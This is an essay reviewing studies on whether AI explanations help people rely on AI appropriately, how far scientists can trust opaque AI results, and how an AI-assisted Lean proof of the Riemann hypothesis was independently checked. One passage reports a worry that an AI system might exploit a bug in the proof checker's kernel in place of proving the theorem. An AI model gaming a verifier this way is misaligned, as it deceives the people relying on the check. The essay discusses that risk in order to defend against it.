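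A sample of 103 people in six groups is small for that conclusion, and the experiment did not test whether the disappointed learners had received the right grades. The description said that the algorithm corrected for bias, which would probably have reassured them just as much if the correction had been faulty. The result is about how to raise trust, so someone selling a bad grading system could use it too.

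Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, instead measured what people did with a model's advice. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices using a simple model. Some participants saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, some participants saw a version that used eight facts about the apartment instead of two. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to how they presented the model.

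People who saw the formula with two facts were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than the others did, even though copying the model would have made people more accurate on average.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who did not. Going by the reported test statistics, the difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second, which used prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

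In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned half the participants that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected less, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, but with it there was no significant difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't.

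In the pneumonia study, a readable model revealed a dangerous mistake to experts who were examining it for faults before anyone used it. The participants here were trying to price one apartment after another, and seeing the formula hindered them. It did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who used it as the pneumonia researchers used theirs, to look for the model's weaknesses. They could see how much the model valued bathrooms, and from that they could work out what sort of apartment it would get wrong.

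### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Several earlier studies reported that explanations make people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study about spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Like the deferential doctor, people could improve this way just by following the AI more often, so the result does not show that explanations helped them judge when the AI was right.

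Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most, which the researchers usually found with LIME. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

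On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, which the averages hid. When the AI was unsure, the researchers also presented the case for a second answer. This made people agree less with the AI's doubtful answers but did not significantly increase their accuracy, because someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer.

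The logic questions show why an explanation may not help. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, in the same concise style. If the arguments for wrong answers are as convincing as those for right answers, a convincing argument is no evidence that an answer is right. In Kotzen's formula, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

People can avoid this if they already know enough to see that the argument is bad. Explanations of the AI's answer improved accuracy on the book reviews by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could classify those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious mistakes. Similarly, Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist knows that pixels far from a lesion are irrelevant to cancer, but a patient looking at the same heatmap might not.

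### When checking is cheap

Expertise is one thing that makes an explanation easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit. If a right answer earns someone a dollar and the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer can gain them at most 20 cents on average. If the AI is wrong one time in twenty, checking can gain them at most 5 cents. People therefore have the least reason to check the most accurate systems. Someone who never checks such a system will accept all of its mistakes, and each one will count as overreliance, but never checking may still be sensible when little is at stake.

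An explanation can affect whether people trust an AI's answer by making the answer easier to check. In earlier experiments, explanations often did not make checking easier. For example, when people had to estimate the calories in a photographed meal, the AI explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much effort as estimating the calories without help.

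Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its path through the maze, and when it was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no difference in 10-by-10 mazes, as the theory predicts, since people could easily solve those themselves. It also didn't help in 25-by-25 mazes, where the researchers had expected it to.

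The other studies mostly fitted the theory. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, for instance when people saw a highlighted path instead of a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also overrelied less when they earned more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

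These studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the explanations in them were unusually easy to check. If a path leads to an exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, whether or not the path reflects how the AI found it. A heatmap can't confirm the label on a mole in this way, because a classifier can base its label on exactly the right part of the image and still be wrong. Some medical explanations come closer. For example, a program that reads X-rays could mark a thin fracture that a radiologist had overlooked, and she could then see it for herself.

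Designers can also make people think harder, for instance by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people accept fewer correct answers. Participants did best with the versions of the system they liked and trusted least. A company that chose a design by asking users how much they trusted it, the question Kizilcec put to his participants, could easily pick one that people use less well.

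### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants looked for explanations and sources, and lost confidence when the model contradicted itself.

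Next, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before giving their own answers, they saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The first two columns below show the results. The last two show how often people would answer correctly if the model were right 50% or 90% of the time and they accepted its right answers and its wrong answers as often as they did in the experiment.

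| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People right if the model is right 50% of the time | People right if the model is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, as in the experiment with beer reviews. Sources without an explanation made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But sources alone are best only if the model is often wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, people would do better with both sources and explanations, mainly because explanations make them more willing to agree.

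Without an explanation or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The effects might differ for questions people know something about.

It is also surprising that the sources helped so much, since people clicked on them only 22% to 28% of the time. Some participants said that links made an answer more credible just by being there. This did little harm here because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but it could also lead people to trust a model that invents its sources.

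Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. In one, more than two thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or missing. As in the maze, the explanation contained what people needed to catch the mistake. However, the researchers did not assign the inconsistencies at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

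The explanations in this experiment were paragraphs of supporting facts, not chains of thought, which can be much longer. A longer text would give readers more chances to find a contradiction, but it might also impress them, and the experiment cannot show which effect is stronger. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which language models expressed doubt in words or highlighted the doubtful parts of an answer. Only some of these methods helped people rely on the models appropriately.

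All these experiments count accepting a right answer as appropriate reliance, whatever the person's reason. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, object that this doesn't distinguish a user who accepts an answer after examining the evidence from one who accepts it because the interface encourages deference. They propose three necessary conditions for warranted reliance on generative AI in high-stakes work. The system must make its limits clear when users are deciding whether to rely on it, let them inspect and challenge its answers, and treat them as people whose own knowledge counts.

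On this view, users must be able to find out whether a source supports the particular claim and why the system selected it, so a list of links is not enough. This demand is sensible, but a user who could check a source and never does seems no better off than one who has no source. A reliabilist would also deny that all three conditions are necessary, since people can reasonably believe a well-tested instrument they cannot challenge. Karnatak and colleagues have a good reply for language models, which can do well on one task and fail unexpectedly on a very similar one. A good overall record is then only weak evidence that a particular answer is correct.

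### Can a team's record justify trusting it?

People who use AI are often more accurate than people who don't, but being more accurate than the AI itself is much harder. Suppose a doctor uses a classifier that labels moles with 95% accuracy, so it mislabels 50 out of 1,000. If she corrects 30 of those mistakes, she improves on the classifier only if she overrules fewer than 30 of its 950 correct labels, or about 3%. The more accurate the classifier is, the fewer correct labels she can overrule and still improve on it.

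Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, summarise a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Teams of people and AI often did better than people alone, but on average they did not outperform whichever of the two did better alone. They did significantly worse than that in prediction tasks, but had an advantage in creative tasks, such as producing text or images. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence reliably helped.

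Researchers call it complementarity when a team does beat both of its members. If L is the error rate on a set of cases, a team achieves complementarity when

L(team) < min[ L(human), L(AI) ]

In the experiment with beer reviews, people made errors in 18% of cases, the AI in 16% and the two together in 11%. The team therefore achieved complementarity, with an error rate five percentage points lower than the AI's alone. Ferrario and colleagues propose adding a record of such results to the reliability indicators in Durán's theory. The record would be evidence that the team is reliable, and would help justify a patient, manager or regulator in believing the team's conclusions.

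In one example, a student named Jack solves mathematics exercises with an unreliable language model. He asks it for alternative calculations and checks them against his textbooks. He often corrects the model, and it sometimes leads him to correct himself. Lloyd, who has forgotten to do his homework, therefore has some reason to accept the answers that Jack and the model reach together, though he would have little reason to accept the model's answers alone.

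But complementarity compares the team with its members, and Lloyd needs to know how often the team is right. Consider three teams, of which the first and last are invented:

| | Human's errors | AI's errors | Team's errors | Complementarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poor judges | 60% | 55% | 50% | Yes |
| Beer reviews | 18% | 16% | 11% | Yes |
| An excellent AI | 10% | 1% | 1.2% | No |

The last team deserves the most trust, although it is the only one without complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. But if a patient already knows that a team is wrong in 11% of cases like hers, learning that the AI alone is wrong in 16% does not change the probability that her diagnosis is correct.

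The comparison might still be evidence about new cases. If the doctor has regularly caught the classifier's mistakes, she may also notice when an update makes it worse, which is some reason to expect the team to stay reliable. But in the apartment experiments, people adjusted the model's ordinary predictions too much and its worst prediction too little, so a doctor's record with ordinary moles may be a poor guide to what she will do with a strange one.

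Complementarity is more useful to the clinic, which has to decide whether the doctor and the classifier should work together at all. For that decision it also needs to know the cost. Ferrario and colleagues define the net gain as

net gain = min[ L(human), L(AI) ] − L(team) − λc

where c is the cost of working together and λ converts that cost into errors. Suppose that reviewing each label takes the doctor two minutes and reduces errors from 5% to 4%. For 1,000 moles, she spends 2,000 minutes to prevent ten errors, or 200 minutes for each. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are and what else she could do with the time, so the clinic has to choose λ and defend its choice. In another of their examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree, and the small gain from further discussion may not justify delaying a trial.

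To calculate any of this, the clinic must record the doctor's own judgement, the classifier's label, their joint conclusion and the true diagnosis. In 2022 Ferrario and Loi thought that such data would be hard to collect, and that patients would be unlikely to see it because poor results would harm the doctor. They therefore suggested that patients could take explainability as a rough sign that a doctor and an AI work well together. It is a weak sign, because explanations have often failed to make such teams more accurate. A clinic that wants its patients' trust will have to measure how its doctors perform with the classifier. It should report the results separately for different groups of patients, and measure again when the manufacturer changes the classifier.

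## Can science rely on AI results that nobody can explain?

A clinic can check its doctors and its classifier against biopsies. But scientists often use AI on questions that nobody has answered yet, and other scientists then build on the results. Whether they should rely on results that nobody can explain depends partly on why scientists believe each other.

### Why scientists have to trust each other

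No scientist can check everything she relies on. A study of a new drug may need chemists, statisticians and doctors, none of whom could judge all of it. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s and 1990s that each member of such a team knows only part of the evidence and has to trust colleagues for the rest. He called their trustworthiness "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

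Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls this the necessary trust view and reports that most philosophers who study science as a social activity accept it. They mean trust in the moral sense, which involves more than reliance. For example, colleagues trust a statistician not to fake her results or steal their ideas. They also trust her value judgements, such as how she weighs false alarms against missed cancers when deciding how to classify borderline tumours.

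Scientists review each other's papers and keep records that others can inspect. These checks reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, because reviewers have to be honest too.

On this view, scientists rely on instruments by trusting people, just as we trust the engineers who built a bridge when we cross it. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can rely on it because someone else does know and can answer for it.

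### Nobody to answer for the network

Koskinen argues that neural networks break this chain. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists may depend on work they cannot check only if they have good reason to trust someone who can answer for it.
2. To answer for an instrument, a person has to understand how it works, including any value judgements built into it.
3. Nobody understands a trained neural network in this way, not even its developers.
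4. So nobody can answer for the network, and scientists who depend on its outputs do so blindly.

One of her examples is a small, round, colourful pattern, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that anyone can print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then label the scene "toaster", whatever else is in it, and nobody is entirely sure why. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler mistake.

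Koskinen considers whether a scientist and an AI system could together count as one agent who answers for the result. Some philosophers allow this if the human can tell when something goes wrong, which the user of an opaque network often can't. Andy Clark drops this condition because we do not monitor our own memories either. Koskinen replies that researchers are suspicious of memory too, and that historians, for example, do not simply accept people's recollections. Scientists have to defend a claim with reasons that others can examine, however they came up with it. If the claim rests only on a network's output, they may have no such reasons.

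She grants that Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use opaque systems, but she objects that it leaves out who is responsible for those systems.

### Can developers take responsibility?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, rejects the second step. Parents are usually liable for what their three-year-old breaks, although they cannot follow what happens in the child's brain. Peters thinks developers can similarly take responsibility for a network if they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures.

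The child is a poor example because the parents' liability gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. In a 2024 response that Peters quotes in *Living with Uncertainty*, Koskinen similarly wrote that developers can be morally and perhaps legally responsible for a tool without being able to take "informed epistemic responsibility" for it.

Peters has a better argument. Like Oh's defence of post-hoc explanations, it starts from the opacity of experts' own minds. If people can answer only for processes they fully understand, a neuroradiologist cannot answer for her own reading of a brain scan, and science without AI also fails Koskinen's test.

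Koskinen replies that scientists can give their colleagues everything they need to evaluate a conclusion. Peters asks what that includes. The neuroradiologist might support a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to amyloid plaques on the scan, describing her training and citing her record. A developer could point to a highlighted region of the scan, describe the network's training and report its accuracy.

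The comparison works for training and track record, but less well for the plaques. A colleague can look for the plaques on the scan, and they support the diagnosis whether or not they led the neuroradiologist to make it. A highlighted region supports a diagnosis in this way only if it contains something experts already recognise as a sign of disease. Peters's argument therefore holds for familiar signs, but Koskinen's worry remains for patterns that only the network can detect. Those may be the patterns scientists most want to learn about.

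According to Peters, developers must do more than make a system reliable. They must also work with scientists on the design, have experts validate the system, and supply explanations that are understandable and sufficiently faithful. Some uncertainty will remain, but Peters points out that empirical science always risks false positives and false negatives, and suggests that trust should come in degrees. This is reasonable, though scientists can often estimate a standard test's false positive rate, while nobody could have estimated before Brown's experiment how often a classifier would wrongly label an image a toaster.

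### Trusting the testers

AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned from a public archive of shapes that scientists had worked out by experiment. DeepMind tested it in a competition that uses proteins whose shapes were recently discovered but are not yet public, so no competitor can train on the answers.

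*Of Opaque Oracles* (Ortmann 2025) presents AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. Ortmann argues that scientists need compelling empirical evidence that the network is reliable for the task at hand, and trustworthy researchers who tested it properly. In Ortmann's view, they do not also need to trust that anyone understands what the network has learned.

This reply keeps more of the necessary trust view than it seems to. Scientists still depend on people, but they depend on those who tested the network rather than on someone who understands it. The testers can be held responsible for choosing fair cases and reporting the failures. The reply requires giving up only the second step of Koskinen's argument, and the AlphaFold2 case is a good reason to do so.

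Her point about value judgements is harder to answer this way. A predicted protein shape can be compared with the real one. But suppose a network sorts a million social media posts into "hateful" and "not hateful" for a study. The testers can report that it agrees with human judges on 95% of a sample, but the judges had to decide what counts as hateful, and nobody may know what standard the network applies to posts on which the judges would disagree.

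### Discovery and justification

The dispute does not arise for some uses of AI. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they establish whether it is true. Duede argues that a network's opacity does not matter if the network only suggests an idea and scientists justify it by other means. Koskinen and Peters agree with Duede's argument.

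Duede's best example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot with numbers that stay the same however someone bends or stretches it. Some of these numbers are geometric and others algebraic, and researchers suspected that the two kinds were connected. They trained a neural network to predict an algebraic number, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was probably a connection.

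The researchers then measured which inputs the predictions depended on most, and found three. From these, mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They constructed knots that violated their first guess, revised it and proved the following theorem for every hyperbolic knot K, a very large class of knots:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

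Here σ is the signature, vol and inj are two more geometric quantities, and c is the same constant for all these knots. The theorem limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature. Its proof does not use the network, so distrust of neural networks is no reason to doubt it.

The other example is predicting where earthquake aftershocks occur. The best theory had an AUC of 0.583, only a little better than guessing, while a neural network achieved 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three of these, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geologists had not thought these quantities relevant, but could now build them into the theory and test it without the network.

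The separation is less complete here than with the knots. A proof establishes a result about knots, but a theory of aftershocks needs support from data. If researchers chose the theory's terms because they matched the network's forecasts, and then tested it on the same earthquakes the network had learned from, the theory could repeat the network's mistakes. They would need to test it on other earthquakes.

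Duede is less convincing about cases in which the network's output is itself the finding. Duede counts predictions of protein shapes among these cases and says that, for now, only transparency can justify such outputs. Ortmann's account of AlphaFold2 suggests otherwise. In another paper, Duede accepts that scientists can in principle be justified in trusting the reliability of deep learning, and asks whether their grounds are of a philosophically new kind.

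### A proof that nobody had read

People proved the theorem about knots, but in November 2026 an AI system helped produce a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. As Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof, which he found with Claude, in a four-page note. There was no paper, and the proof itself was 17 million lines of code, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

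The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs in enough detail for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. MIT lecture notes describe the kernel as the only component that anyone has to trust, and call everything else, including code from language models, "untrusted search".

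This works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If someone tells us that 2,021 is 43 times 47, we can check by multiplying, however they found those factors. Similarly, the kernel accepts or rejects a proof by the same rules whether Claude, a mathematician or a random number generator wrote it. Whether the proof is correct therefore doesn't depend on Claude's opacity or its reliability, even if Claude had produced a thousand faulty proofs first.

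So Duede's claim passes this test, although the case goes beyond Duede's examples. The AI contributed to the justification as well as the idea, but others can check that justification without knowing anything about the AI.

### What the proof's readers still have to trust

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the proof checker Lean, gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The formal statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, though nobody could prove it.

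The code may also not match the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have believed that the code verified the paper's main theorem.

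Some theorem statements are very hard to check. One company has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and one blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

The Riemann hypothesis was in a much better position. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of it more than a year before the proof appeared. That statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

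The checking program could also be wrong. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that AI agents have become very good at finding bugs, including in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an AI system do this without being asked, but thought the kernel needed a better defence.

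Breitner therefore supervised Claude in writing another checker, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Claude also helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the checking does not depend on Claude alone. Lean's official kernel checked Claude's proof about con-leche, and several checkers that other people wrote in different programming languages also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a false proof would have to pass all of them.

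The chain of checks ends in set theory, which mathematicians assume anyway, and in a few checking programs, which are far smaller than the proof. People therefore still need the checking programs and the statement being proved to be transparent, but they don't need Claude to be, which makes the demand much easier to meet.

Most people who believe the result will not run the checks themselves and have to trust those who do. When the blogger tried to compile an earlier proof from Anthropic, 13 million lines long, the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the newer proof, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein,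 2026) found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption.

The necessary trust view therefore fits this case well. Named people can answer for the statement, the checkers and the tests, without anyone having to answer for what went on inside Claude. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work.

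### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (March 2026) argued that answers are fragile when people cannot survey the reasoning behind them, so even in mathematics a skilled person has to check. This fairly describes ordinary papers. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers have already been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. But the argument does not apply to the Riemann proof, where computers checked every step and skilled people were needed mainly to vet the statement and the checkers.

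However, the certificate does not explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still assumed thirteen hypotheses without proving them. The Lean proof has no gaps at these points, but nobody had yet turned the checked code for them into an argument that people can follow.

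Every step of the Lean proof is methodologically acceptable, as Humphreys wanted, but people still did not understand the proof. This supports Creel's point that tracing every step is not enough for understanding.

This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but it matters more to mathematicians who want to use the new ideas on other problems. They may soon be able to. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of only about 76,000 lines, which also passed all the checks. They wrote another edition, of about 300,000 lines, meant to be more readable.

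### Predictions that scientists use before checking

No program can check that a protein really folds the way AlphaFold predicts, as a kernel can check a proof. Someone has to do an experiment. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (Zakharova, 2024) notes that most of AlphaFold's predictions remain untested, and that scientists take them at face value in further modelling, for instance when designing drugs, and do experiments only much later.

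Errors can build up. Suppose a model of a cell uses 20 predicted shapes, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36%. Scientists may also find the mistakes hard to spot, because generative models can produce outputs that are wrong but look plausible, as *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (Rathkopf, 2025) discusses.

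The final trial protects patients from wrong predictions better than it keeps those predictions out of science. If a drug designed around a wrongly predicted shape does not work, the trial will probably reveal that. But it may not reveal which earlier prediction was wrong, and other researchers may continue to use that prediction.

AlphaFold's success might show that it has learned something true about proteins, which would be a reason to believe its untested predictions too. Philosophers have long defended scientific theories in this way, arguing that the theories' success would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (2024) concludes that if this argument is sound for theories, a version of it is sound for some AI systems as well. But the networks that detected COVID-19 from marks on X-rays also succeeded until researchers tried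 them at other hospitals. A system's success is evidence that it has learned something true only if the tests were varied enough to expose that kind of shortcut.

Zakharova's paper also asks whether such predictions count as scientific knowledge at all. In a 2025 version of *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, the problem takes the form of three claims that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
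- Predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established scientific principles.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

The paper keeps the first two and rejects the last. It draws on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to the community, and that a result counts as knowledge because of the role it plays there, whether or not any individual understands it. This may explain how an opaque result can be knowledge, but a biologist still needs to know how well AlphaFold does on proteins like hers to decide which predictions she can safely use.

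### Deferring to AI as to an expert

People constantly believe experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. *AI and the expert* (Ross 2022) suggests that our relation to some opaque AI systems may be similar enough that we could model our use of them on the division of labour between experts and laypeople.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) works out when this kind of deference is justified. Lange considers an AI system an "artificial epistemic authority" for a person if it is reliable and much better placed than that person to know about a subject. The question is what people should then do with their own opinions.

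Preemptionism holds that people should set aside their own reasons and adopt the system's verdict. If the system is right more often than they are, mixing in their own judgement will tend to make them less accurate. Bjerring and Busch take a similar position when they advise doctors to align their verdicts with a better judge. Lange objects that the system may not have considered everything the person knows, and that its impressive record can make people assume it has. A doctor who drops her own reasons and gets none in return also has no basis for noticing a mistake.

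Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which people add the system's output to their other evidence. In the clinic where 1% of moles are malignant, only 5 of the 9,410 moles that the classifier labelled benign were cancerous, or about 1 in 1,900. Suppose one of these patients says that the mole has grown quickly, and suppose fast growth is 20 times as common in malignant moles as in harmless ones, whatever the label. This new evidence raises the risk to about 1 in 95. A preemptionist doctor would ignore what the patient said and still put the risk at 1 in 1,900.

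In practice, Lange's rule is that people should defer to such a system unless one of four conditions holds:

| Reason not to defer | Example with the mole classifier |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the area for which people have validated the system | The patient is a child, and the tests included only adults |
| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | The classifier often fails on dark skin |
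| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | An equally accurate classifier labels the mole benign |
| The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider | The patient says that the mole has grown |

This rule is cruder than the view it is meant to express. If none of the conditions holds, the user defers, as a preemptionist would. If one does hold, the rule does not specify how much weight the user should still give the output. The calculation with the growing mole is better, but it needs numbers that a doctor will rarely have.

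To apply the rule's last condition, users must also have some idea of what information the system used. This is easy when a classifier's only input is a photograph, which leaves out anything the patient said, but much harder when a language model is given the patient's whole file and may have used only half of it. Users also have to keep their own skills, because a doctor who has deferred to the system for years may no longer recognise a reason to stop.

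Lange concludes that few current AI systems easily qualify as authorities. Their developers would have to show sustained accuracy in a particular area, provide a way to keep checking it, and give users a way to detect when one of the four conditions holds. Lange thinks narrow medical imaging systems come closest, if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question strange results. The mole classifier, which was tested on 100 photographs, does not yet qualify.
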